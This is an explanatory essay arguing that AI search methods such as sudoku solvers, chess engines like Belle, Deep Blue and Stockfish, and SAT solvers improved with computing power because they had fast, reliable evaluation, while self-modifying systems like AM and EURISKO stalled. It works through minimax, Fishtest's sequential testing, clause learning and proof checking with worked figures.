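# Cheap, reliable evaluation and why some AI search methods improved with more computing power

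## The question and the competing explanations

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by trying possibilities and keeping the ones that work. A chess program searches through sequences of moves. A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, looks for an assignment of true-or-false values to variables that makes a logical formula true, and an automated theorem prover looks for a chain of inferences from axioms to a theorem. All three kinds of program date from the 1950s and early 1960s, and their descendants became far stronger as computers grew faster. In the 1970s, a few researchers tried to build more ambitious self-modifying systems, which change their own rules or code and have to decide which changes to keep. The early systems showed promise but then stopped improving.

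Chess has the clearest numbers. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with that lead can expect to score about 80% against the weaker one. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, but better programming may explain some of that, since the programs with the most computing power were mostly also the newest. For SAT solvers, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) found that two decades of better algorithms had improved performance at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

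The programs that worked on themselves have no such curve. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, invented mathematical concepts by altering small pieces of code, and for a while it looked very promising. But Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also write new rules of thumb for itself. Its control code was also stored in a form it could edit, but Lenat (1983) reported in *EURISKO* that letting it do so had always led to bugs.

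Why did faster machines greatly improve some AI search methods but help others so little? One possible explanation is that only the first group had a quick, reliable way to distinguish good results from bad ones.

### The search loop

Sudoku is a convenient small example. The puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some digits filled in, and the task is to fill in the rest so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A simple program picks an empty cell, enters a digit that does not clash with those already in the grid, and moves to the next cell. When no digit fits, it undoes its last choice and tries another.

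That is a loop of proposing, judging and keeping. The loop proposes candidates, and the evaluation is the procedure that judges how good each one is. In sudoku the evaluation is exact, meaning that it is always correct by the rules of the task. It also takes very little computation, because a program can check a finished grid by examining 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the original clues are still there.

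The time per verdict is the computing time needed to judge one candidate. In *Nerd Sniped*, an account of writing a fast sudoku solver, t-dillon timed a program much like the one above. It solved about 363,000 easy puzzles a second, with 35 clues on average, but only 1.9 a second when the puzzles had 17 clues, the fewest that can pin down a single solution. Dividing the time by the number of guesses gives roughly 50 billionths of a second per guess on the easy puzzles and 24 on the 17-clue puzzles, so judging each guess took no longer. The program was slower on the 17-clue puzzles because it had to make 22 million guesses per puzzle instead of 54.

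A fast, exact check is not enough, because the hit rate, the share of proposed candidates that turn out to be useful, also matters. Suppose the program had to fill all 64 empty cells of a 17-clue Sudoku before it could check anything. There are about 10^61 ways to fill them and only one is right, so the program would never finish, even with an exact check. The real program avoids this problem by checking unfinished grids. If the first five digits it enters produce a clash, it can rule out every grid that begins with those five.

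Most evaluations outside puzzles and proofs are inexact and can have two kinds of error. Noise is random error, which averages out slowly over repeated trials. If the results of single trials have standard deviation σ and two candidates differ by d, telling them apart takes on the order of (σ/d)² trials, so detecting an improvement a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. Bias is systematic error, which repeating the trials does not reduce.

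The difference between noise and bias matters when a program makes many attempts. Suppose it tries a million changes, of which one in a thousand helps, and uses a test that passes every good change and one bad change in a hundred. It keeps 1,000 good changes and about 10,000 bad ones. If the test's mistakes are noise, a second independent run on those 11,000 changes leaves the 1,000 good ones and about 100 bad ones, with little extra computing. If the mistakes are bias, the same 10,000 bad changes pass every time the test is run. How accurate the test has to be also depends on how many of the proposed changes are good. If half of them were, a single run of the same test would be enough, because only about 1% of the changes it passed would be bad.

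### Judging an answer and judging a program

Checking a filled-in sudoku is a task-level judgement because it concerns one answer to one problem. Suppose someone proposes a new rule that the solver should always work next on the cell with the fewest possible digits. Whether this rule improves the solver over many puzzles is a program-level judgement. It requires running the old and new versions and comparing them, because checking a grid's 27 rows, columns and boxes only shows whether that one answer is correct.

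Sometimes a new rule clearly saves time. When t-dillon added this one, the solver went from about 30 puzzles a second to about 750 on a collection of 1,465 hard puzzles, and guesses per puzzle fell from 1.4 million to under 650. A later addition looked for clusters of statements that all imply one another and drew further conclusions from them. Every conclusion was valid, and the solver needed fewer guesses than the fastest rival programs, so anyone who scored versions by the number of guesses would have kept the addition. But finding the clusters took more time than it saved, so the solver ran slower than it had without them.

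The choice of test puzzles can mislead just as badly. The 17-clue puzzles that overwhelmed the basic solver are among the easiest for solvers with slightly better reasoning. Nobody can test a solver on every puzzle, either. *Unbiased Statistics of a Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Berthier, 2011) estimated that there are about 3.1 × 10^37 minimal sudoku puzzles, which have exactly one solution but would have more if any clue were removed. Counting puzzles that are equivalent by symmetry only once leaves 2.5 × 10^25. A solver that completed a million per second would need about 800 billion years to finish them.

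The remaining explanation is sampling, and Berthier did find bias there. Two standard types of puzzle generator produced samples with 46% and 42% of puzzles in the lowest difficulty class, compared with an estimated 29% of all minimal puzzles. Each sample held a million puzzles, so chance does not explain the gap, and generating a billion more the same way would not remove it. Berthier's remedy was a generator that discards its grid and starts again whenever deleting a clue leaves more than one solution. This generator is also biased (it is about 61 times as likely to produce any given 24-clue puzzle as any given 30-clue puzzle), but a formula gives the size of the bias, so one can correct for it. The method required about 250,000 complete grids for each minimal puzzle, and several months of processor time in all.

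More computing power can therefore overcome some biases, if someone understands their source. But Sudoku is an easy case, because each run of the solver ends in an answer that a program can check exactly. The only uncertainty is over which puzzles to run and what to count. A program like AM, whose task was to find interesting mathematics, had no exact way to evaluate even a single result.

### Three explanations of the stall

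According to the evaluation explanation, methods improved with computing power where they could judge candidates quickly and reliably, because a faster machine could then judge more candidates correctly in the same time. A self-modifying system has to judge whole programs, and those judgements are slow, noisy and often biased. On this view, a stalled system with a thousand times more compute would generate a thousand times more changes to itself but be hardly better at telling which ones to keep. If noise was the only problem, however, and the extra compute went into repeated trials, the system should start to improve.

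The compute-scarcity explanation is that the computers of the time were too slow. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a general pattern in which large-scale search beat hand-built human knowledge, first in chess and twenty years later in Go. Someone who extends that pattern to self-modifying systems would expect a stalled program to start improving again on a much faster machine, without any change to its evaluation method or the notation for its rules.

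The representation explanation and the term "hit rate" both come from Lenat. He argued that AM's edits to code in the programming language LISP often gave sensible new concepts because LISP and mathematics are closely related. The same kinds of edit applied to rules of thumb "almost always produced useless" new rules. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, likewise gave representation a "crucial and unique role". If they were right, faster hardware alone helps only slowly. Where one edit in a million gives a useful rule, a machine a thousand times faster finds a thousand times as many, but an improvement that needs two such edits at once turns up about once in a trillion tries. A better notation should help even on the old hardware. Lenat designed a language for EURISKO that spread each rule over dozens of slots, and reported that simple edits then usually gave meaningful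 variants. EURISKO's later record is therefore both a source of this explanation and a test of it.

Someone could now try the experiment with more compute, because the program's source code has been recovered. The GitHub user seveno4 posted it in the repository *EURISKO*, and it runs under Medley Interlisp, a revived version of an old LISP system.

### Where the evaluation explanation comes from

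Sutton is an early source for this explanation too. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) states a "Verification Principle" that a program can build up knowledge and keep it correct "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". If a program cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to find and fix its errors, so it can grow no larger than what they can keep track of. Sutton's example is the early chess programs in which programmers wrote down what kind of move to make in each kind of position. The more advice they added, the more the rules interfered with one another, and programs that searched overtook the rule-based ones. In a companion note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) pointed out that giving a program knowledge takes much less work than enabling it to verify that knowledge. Telling a robot that something is a doorway takes a moment. To let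 the robot find out for itself that it was wrong, its designers must also give it a test, such as whether it managed to get through, and a way for a failure to correct its later judgements.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the most famous success of search, but the essay concedes that it met Sutton's principle only in part. It verified its choice of move by searching ahead, but it relied on a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed itself. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function. Deep Blue's assessments of moves were also inexact, because it could not search to the end of the game and had to depend on the scoring function's accuracy.

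Sutton returned to the theme in 2026. According to The Decoder's article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and holds that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation. A model may produce something new and good, but it is lost if nothing identifies it as good. His criticism applies to models that do not test their own output while running. He counts systems that add such a test, including AlphaGo in Go and AlphaProof in mathematics, as capable of true discovery. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar distinction between fields. In mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes very little time or money, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been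 open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of an answer. This fits the evaluation explanation, though biology differs from mathematics in many other ways.

The most explicit version is by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that AI becomes easier to train for a task in direct proportion to how easily its solutions can be checked, and lists five properties that make checking easy:

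1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely. Wei calls this "low noise", but it rules out bias too.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a plain pass or fail.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore provides much less evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check than about its success on checkable ones.

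Wei's law is also a claim about training neural networks. Its rationale is that a network learns most when it can take many small steps, each with a clear signal about whether the last attempt was good. Deep Blue and the classic SAT solvers did not learn that way, so applying the list to them extends Wei's argument. Fast and parallel checking still matters for them, because it lets a search cover more candidates in the same time, whether or not the system learns from the results. The fifth property is less clearly relevant. A finished sudoku is either right or wrong, but solvers cope because they can reject a bad grid long before it is full.

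## Judging chess moves and judging changes to a chess program

The rules of chess give an exact evaluation only when the game is over, and most positions are dozens of moves from the end. A chess program can therefore rarely reject a move with the certainty of a sudoku solver that finds a repeated digit. Deep Blue and other chess programs became strong by searching with approximate scores.

### Choosing a move with approximate scores

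The standard method is minimax search. The program looks a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and applies a scoring function to the final positions, which are the leaves of the search tree. A simple scoring function adds up each side's pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program then works backwards from the leaves, taking the highest available score when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's.

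In this small example White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after two plies | Score after a third ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +3 | +2.5 |
| A | a2 | −1 | White gives checkmate |
| B | b1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | b2 | +1 | +1 |

With a two-ply search, Black would answer A with a2, so A scores −1. Black would answer B with b1, so B scores +0.5 and the program plays B. A three-ply search finds that White can answer a2 with checkmate, so Black has to play a1 instead. A then scores +2.5 and the program plays A. The checkmate is the only exact result in the table, and the program still chooses between A and B by comparing two estimates, +2.5 and +0.5.

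The program can skip some of this work. If the two-ply search evaluates B first and gets +0.5, it can reject A as soon as it scores a2 at −1, whatever a1 is worth. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the move that the search picks. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, but with pruning, each extra ply multiplied the work of early programs by only about 5.5.

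Looking deeper may not help when the leaf scores are inexact. If a position has 35 equally good moves and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a pawn, the top-scoring move will look about a full pawn better than it is. Minimax makes a selection like this at every ply, so if all errors were of that kind, extra depth could make the program's choices worse. But many of the largest errors in chess come from captures and threats that a few more plies will settle, like the checkmate above. Experiments are needed to measure how much depth helps in practice.

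### Belle and Deep Blue

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories (not the Thompson behind the study of chess records from 1957 to 2019) ran the best-known early experiments on Belle, a chess machine he built with Joe Condon. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, by 1980 Belle had special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions. It examined 160,000 positions per second and cost about $17,000.

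In the late 1970s, Thompson matched Belle against copies of itself that differed only in search depth. In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The 3-ply version scored 4 points against the 4-ply version, and the 4-ply version scored 5.5 against the 5-ply version. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rates chess programs by converting a score s, written as a fraction, to an Elo gap of −400 log₁₀(1/s − 1). By this formula, the results suggest that the deeper-searching versions were stronger by about 241 and 168 points. But with only 20 games per match, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 90 points, so the drop from 241 to 168 may be noise.

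In the second, larger experiment, versions searching 4 to 9 plies each played 20 games against every other version, for a total of 300 games. Between 4 and 6 plies, the results fitted a rule of thumb from the time that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. Searching one more ply took about 5.5 times as much work, so it added about 250 points. Above a rating of about 2,000, the gains per ply were smaller than the rule predicted. Thompson did not think the curve had flattened much by then, and roughly extrapolated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle searched 8 plies and had a rating of around 2,300.

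That forecast held up well. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, it usually searched all lines to about 12 plies and the sharpest ones further. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, and its designer, Hsu (1999), reported in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. General-purpose processors searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few and scored the final positions. The whole machine searched about 200 million positions per second, well below the chips' combined maximum, because it was hard to keep them all busy with useful work. Hsu nevertheless called speed "secondary" in the design. The chips scored positions on thousands of features, and Sutton objected that people had tuned the weights.

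A rough calculation suggests diminishing returns from speed. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, or a little over ten doublings. If each doubling had added 100 points, Deep Blue's rating would have been around 3,300. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, and Deep Blue's 58% score against him suggests a rating of about 2,860, which works out to 54 points per doubling. A rating based on six games is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 100 points, but the shortfall is more than four times that. Some of it may come from the inefficiency of running 480 chips at once.

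Later figures are higher, so it's hard to say how quickly the returns shrink. In the 1957–2019 records, ratings rose by about 73 points per doubling, though that includes some of the effect of better programming. For Stockfish, a free program that is now the strongest on ordinary processors, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a conversion equivalent to 99 points per doubling. This figure probably overstates the gain against other opponents, because matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating gaps.

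The value of a ply has changed. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked other chess programmers whether Thompson's old estimate still held, and one replied that an extra ply was now worth about 50 points. Modern programs spend much less time on moves that look poor, so an extra ply often takes less than twice the time, but the search is also more likely to miss something.

Raw speed accounts for little of the progress since Deep Blue. Even on the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search just over 500 million positions per second, about 2.5 times as many as Deep Blue. On ordinary computers, which are far slower, Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3,650 in November 2026. Ratings from computer matches are not directly comparable with human ones, but Stockfish's is far higher. More selective search and better scoring each explain part of the progress. In 2020 Stockfish began using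 a small neural network for most of its scoring, and that release reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one.

Go shows that exact final results are not enough. Players count territory at the end of a game, and the winner is as certain as after a checkmate, yet in 1997 the best Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. Go has several times as many legal moves per position as chess, which makes deep search harder, and it has no equivalent of counting pieces, so programs had no good way to score the positions where their search stopped. From 2006, programs began to judge an unfinished position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. Each result was exact, but the average was a noisy and biased estimate of the position's strength because the moves were poor. Playing more games reduced the noise, and searching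 more deeply before the random play began reduced some of the bias. Programs quickly reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated the winner from an unfinished position, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Computers were also much faster by then, but programs had no good way to use the extra speed until they could judge unfinished positions.

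### How the Stockfish project tests a change

Choosing a move is a task-level judgement. Stockfish's developers also have to make program-level judgements about proposed changes to the code. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers on which the old and new versions play each other. Pieced together from Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* and Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the procedure runs like this:

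1. A developer submits a change, which should contain a single idea.
2. Volunteers' machines download the source code of both versions and a file of opening positions, and play batches of games in the background. Each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.
3. The machines send the results to a central server, which stops the test once the evidence is strong enough either way.
4. If the change passes, the developer starts a second test with six times as much thinking time.
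5. If it passes again, the project's maintainers review the code. They can still turn it down, for instance because it adds too much complexity for a small gain.

The stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT. It compares two hypotheses as the games are played, so a terrible change can be rejected early. With a fixed number of games, a terrible change would take as long to test as a promising one. In Stockfish's first stage, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the hypotheses are that the change is worth 0 rating points and that it is worth 2. The server divides the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, then takes the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero. The change passes if the ratio rises to 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. The games continue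 until it reaches one of these limits.

The limit of 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. With this limit, a change that adds no strength has about a 5% chance of passing, and a change that adds 2 points has about a 5% chance of failing. In a match without draws, each win would add about 0.0057 to the ratio and each loss would subtract about 0.0058, so a change would need more than 500 games to pass even if the new version won them all. Because losses count slightly more, the ratio drifts downwards when the two versions are equally strong. On average, the test would take about 160,000 games to reach a verdict on a change with no effect, and about 260,000 on one that adds 1 point, which is halfway between the hypotheses. A change that weakened the program by 5 points would fail after about 30,000 games.

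Many games in real matches are draws. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest sets its bounds in "normalized Elo", a rescaled unit that makes the expected length of a test depend only on the bounds. The run lengths above therefore still apply, but the corresponding size of improvement varies with the draw rate and the openings.

Developers use a more lenient version of the test, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, when they want to remove code, since a simpler program that plays equally well is worth having. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025) lists one such change from August 2025, which removed a little code for detecting stalemates. At the short time limit, the simplified version won 49,633 games, lost 49,582 and drew 92,305. At the longer one, it won 54,643, lost 54,618 and drew 103,673. Accepting the change took over 400,000 games, of which the simplified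 version won 76 more than it lost.

Most proposed changes fail. Stockfish's developers reported testing nearly 13,000 changes for version 15, released in 2022, and keeping the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year, or about 77,000 for each change tested and 5 million for each one kept. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games using over 20,900 years of processor time, an average of about 64 seconds per game. At that rate, testing a change takes 57 days of processor time on average.

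Even the slowest machines that Fishtest accepts search a position in less than two millionths of a second, so judging a change to Stockfish takes over a trillion times as much computing time as searching one position. This is practical because the games can run in parallel. According to Stockfish 16's release notes, the network has tens of thousands of processor cores, and 10,000 cores could get through 57 days of work in about eight minutes.

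### How many games a verdict takes

A fixed-length test is easier to analyse than an SPRT and shows why the numbers are so large. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, counting errors in both directions, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The earlier rule that telling two candidates apart takes on the order of (σ/d)² trials then becomes

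n = (2.80 × σ / d)²

where n is the number of games, d is the difference in average score, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two error rates. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so without draws σ, the standard deviation of one game's result, is 0.5 in an even match. Telling a 51% score from 50% then takes about 19,600 games.

A score of 51% corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points, and most changes to Stockfish are worth much less. One Elo point raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.14%. If no games were drawn, detecting that difference would take about 950,000 games.

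Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw is closer to the average score than a win or a loss. In the August 2025 test, 48% of the short games were draws, which would cut the number needed to about 490,000. But two very strong versions could draw almost every game, and the difference between them would hardly show. The Chessprogramming Wiki therefore recommends openings that favour one side when the programs are strong. To keep this fair, the two versions play each opening twice and swap colours.

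Pairing also removes a lot of noise. If an opening gives White a large advantage, each version may win as White and lose as Black. The pair then counts as a tie instead of a separate win and loss. The spread of pair results in the August 2025 test implies that about 230,000 games would be enough to detect a difference of one Elo point, less than a quarter of the number needed without draws or pairing.

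For Belle, the same formula means that a 20-game match can reliably detect a gap of around 250 points, about what an extra ply was worth. A 300-game match, as long as Thompson's whole second experiment, could reliably detect a gap of only about 57 points. Nobody in 1980 could have improved Belle through thousands of changes worth a point or two each, because playing enough games to find the good ones would have taken far too long. This supports the compute-scarcity explanation, at least for programs whose changes have small effects and whose tests are noisy. With a thousand times the computing power, developers could test a thousand times as many changes, or detect improvements about 32 times smaller.

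The tests also become slower as a program gets better. The Chessprogramming Wiki suggests bounds of 0 and 10 points for weak programs, 0 and 3 for the top 30, and 0 and 2 for Stockfish. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the bounds, so rejecting a useless change takes about 25 times as long for Stockfish as for a weak program.

### Why a single test lets through too many bad changes

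When few proposed changes are real improvements, even a test with a 5% error rate can accept mostly useless ones, as in the earlier example of a million changes. Suppose 2% of proposed changes are improvements and the others do nothing. A test that passes 80% of the improvements and 5% of the useless changes will accept 16 improvements and 49 useless changes out of every 1,000 proposed, so only about a quarter of the accepted changes are improvements. The program would still get better, but its code would accumulate additions that do nothing.

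Stockfish's second stage removes most of the useless changes that pass the first. If the two stages are independent and each has a 5% error rate in both directions, about 18 good changes and 2 or 3 useless ones would pass both, so roughly 88% of the accepted changes would be real improvements. About 2% of all proposals would be accepted, close to the 1.5% that the project kept for version 15.

Real changes aren't all either good or useless. One contributor to the forum thread *Type I error in LOS based early stopping rule* guessed that most Stockfish changes have an effect very close to zero and that the majority are slightly harmful. Harmful changes have less than a 5% chance of passing, so the calculation overstates how many of them get through. But an improvement worth half the upper bound passes each stage only about half the time, so the project must also reject many small improvements.

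Repeated attempts weaken the protection. A useless change submitted 14 times has about an even chance of passing the first stage at least once. Stockfish allows developers to combine changes that narrowly failed and test them together, which carries this risk. The rules limit a combination to two changes, both trivial, such as adjustments to a number.

Stockfish's proposals come mostly from people who know the program well. A program that altered its own code more or less blindly might have a hit rate of 1 in 5,000. With the same two stages, only about 7% of the changes it accepted would be real improvements. A third stage would raise that to 58% and a fourth to 96%, and these would add little work because so few changes would reach them. But the program would still need about 5,000 first-stage tests for every good change. If noise is the only problem, a low hit rate makes self-improvement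 slow and compute-intensive but not impossible.

### Bias, and what more testing has achieved

Extra stages help in this way only if the test has little bias. Fishtest could be biased in several ways. A change might help in fast games and hurt in slow ones, so the second stage allows more thinking time. For changes that may need still longer games, developers can use a limit of 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move. A change that speeds up the program on one processor can slow it down on another, so the project asks for confirmation on different machines. The server also checks statistically for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

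A subtler risk is that Stockfish might become better at beating its own earlier versions without becoming better at chess. Competitions against other programs provide an independent check. Stockfish has finished first or second in all but one season of the Top Chess Engine Championship since 2013, and has won all of that competition's main events since 2020. The test also measures what the developers want the program to do, which is win games, so it matches its goal more closely than most program-level tests and has little room to reward the wrong thing.

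More testing seems to have produced faster progress. *Estimating Idea Production* compares the number of Fishtest tests completed per day with Stockfish's gains, measured as the increase in computer speed that would have had the same effect. In its best fit, doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster, while each doubling of the program's efficiency makes further progress about 28% slower. The link with testing is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it may not be wholly causal. If a promising new idea attracts volunteers, both testing and progress will rise.

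Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released that September, gained up to 44 over version 18. A program already far stronger than any human was therefore still improving through noisy judgements of changes to the program. This counts against any version of the evaluation explanation that treats such judgements as a barrier in themselves. They work in chess because a game takes about a minute, has an exact result, and measures nearly what the developers want to improve.

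Fishtest could only test changes that somebody had already proposed. In December 2017, after more than four years of Fishtest, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero scored positions with a neural network trained by playing against itself. It ran on Google's specialised chips, so the match was not a clean comparison of methods, but the result showed how much a learned scoring function could do. The network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came instead from programmers working on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Fishtest could then confirm that it was a large improvement.

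Fishtest can tune the numerical constants in the code without people proposing each change. It plays short matches between two versions, one with the constants shifted slightly one way and the other with them shifted the opposite way, then moves the constants a little towards the winner's values. It repeats this over thousands of games, with smaller and smaller steps. This is a narrow kind of automatic self-improvement, and it relies on the same noisy match results as the rest of Fishtest. People still choose which constants to tune and how far each may move.

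## Checking satisfying assignments and comparing SAT solvers

A chess program gets an exact result only when the game ends, so it has to search using estimates. A SAT solver's final answer can be checked exactly. A program can check a satisfying assignment quickly, but checking an answer that none exists can take longer than the search did.

Solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. This formula has three clauses:

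- Clause 1: a or b
- Clause 2: not a or c
- Clause 3: not b or not c

Under the assignment a = true, b = false, c = true, clause 1 holds because a is true, clause 2 because c is true, and clause 3 because b is false. The checker reads each entry at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the formula's length. Finding a satisfying assignment is much harder, because n variables have 2^n possible assignments. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast method for every SAT problem would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

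Now add two more clauses:

- Clause 4: not a or not c
- Clause 5: a or c

No assignment satisfies all five clauses, which anyone can confirm by trying all eight assignments of the three variables. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 assignments, too many to try, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has to supply a proof.

### Clause learning

The standard method in the early 1990s was DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), which guesses values and backtracks much as the simple sudoku program does. Since the late 1990s most leading solvers have used an extension of it called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. It works like this:

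1. The solver picks a variable without a value and guesses one.
2. It works out what the guess forces. If all entries in a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true. The solver repeats this step, known as unit propagation, until nothing more follows.
3. If some clause turns out false, the solver has a conflict. It traces the conflict back through the forced values and combines the clauses responsible into a new one.
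4. It adds the new clause to the formula, undoes guesses back to a point where the new clause forces a value, and carries on from there.
5. It stops when every variable has a value and no clause is false, or when it reaches a conflict without having made any guesses. In the second case the formula is unsatisfiable.

In the five-clause example, suppose the solver guesses that a is true. Clause 2 then forces c to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Clauses 2 and 4 therefore can't both hold when a is true, so the solver learns the clause "not a". With a false, clause 1 forces b to be true, clause 3 forces c to be false, and clause 5 fails. The solver reached this second contradiction without guessing, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

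The saving is greater when a formula has many variables. Suppose the solver had first guessed values for 20 variables that played no part in the conflict. The clause "not a" holds whatever their values are, so the solver can undo all 20 guesses at once. A plain backtracking solver would change the twentieth guess, run into the same conflicts, and could repeat this for about a million combinations.

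Each clause learned in this way follows logically from the formula, so adding it never removes a solution. But a valid clause can still slow the solver down, as valid conclusions did in the sudoku solver, because every clause takes up memory and slows unit propagation. Solvers therefore delete many of their learned clauses, and Glucose, a well-known solver, does so aggressively. There is no exact test for which clauses will be useful or which variable to guess next, so solvers, like chess programs, rely on approximate scores.

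### Proofs that no assignment exists

Learned clauses also form the proof. The solver writes each one to a file and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. In the example, the proof has two lines, "not a" and the empty clause. A separate program checks each line by assuming that the clause is false and running unit propagation. It accepts the clause if this leads to a conflict. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the clause.

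Real proofs can be enormous. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Their formula has one variable per number, which records the number's group, and two clauses per triple, which prevent all three numbers from being in the same group.

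The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided in this way, and a program can check such a division in a second. No such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 still had 3,745 variables, or about 10^1,127 possible assignments. Heule and colleagues split it into a million subproblems, split those again into billions, and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The search took about 35,000 CPU-hours. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 CPU-hours, nearly 60 million times as long as checking the division for 7,824. Since the proof was too large to share, they published a 68-gigabyte record of the splits, from which others can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU-hours.

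The proof format, called DRAT, also allows steps that do not follow from the formula, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, Heule and colleagues could assign the number 2,520 to one of the two groups because the groups are interchangeable. The formula doesn't imply this assignment, but if it has any solution, it has one with 2,520 in that group.

Approximate judgements made a large difference here too. With the default scoring for choosing where to split the problem, Heule and colleagues estimated that the search would take 300,000 CPU-hours. Adjusting the constants by hand cut that to 35,000. Either search would have produced a proof that a program could check exactly, so the improvement came entirely from better guesses about which splits would help.

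A bug in the checker could let it accept an invalid proof, so *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a checker that has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. Producing the proof again took 508 CPU-days, converting it into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The result still depends on the formula expressing the original problem correctly, but the program that generated the formula had only 19 lines, so a person could check it.

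Most proofs are far smaller, but checking them still takes substantial time. The annual SAT Competition counts a problem as unsolved if the solver answers "unsatisfiable" and the checker runs out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports limits of 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking, and says that checking usually takes about as long as solving. A quick check of the final answer therefore cannot explain why solvers are efficient on unsatisfiable problems. The quick, exact checks that help the search are the steps of unit propagation, which rule out huge numbers of assignments before the solver has filled them in.

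### Faster machines and better algorithms

In their time-leap experiment, Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many it solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
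| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers solved 94 on the old computer. By this measure, better algorithms helped somewhat more than better hardware. But the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in each group solved.

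The new solvers on the new computer solved an average of 191 problems. Better hardware alone had added 27 problems and better algorithms alone 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum. This may be partly because the new solvers' designers had modern hardware in mind. MapleSat solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old computer it solved fewer than siege did on the new one.

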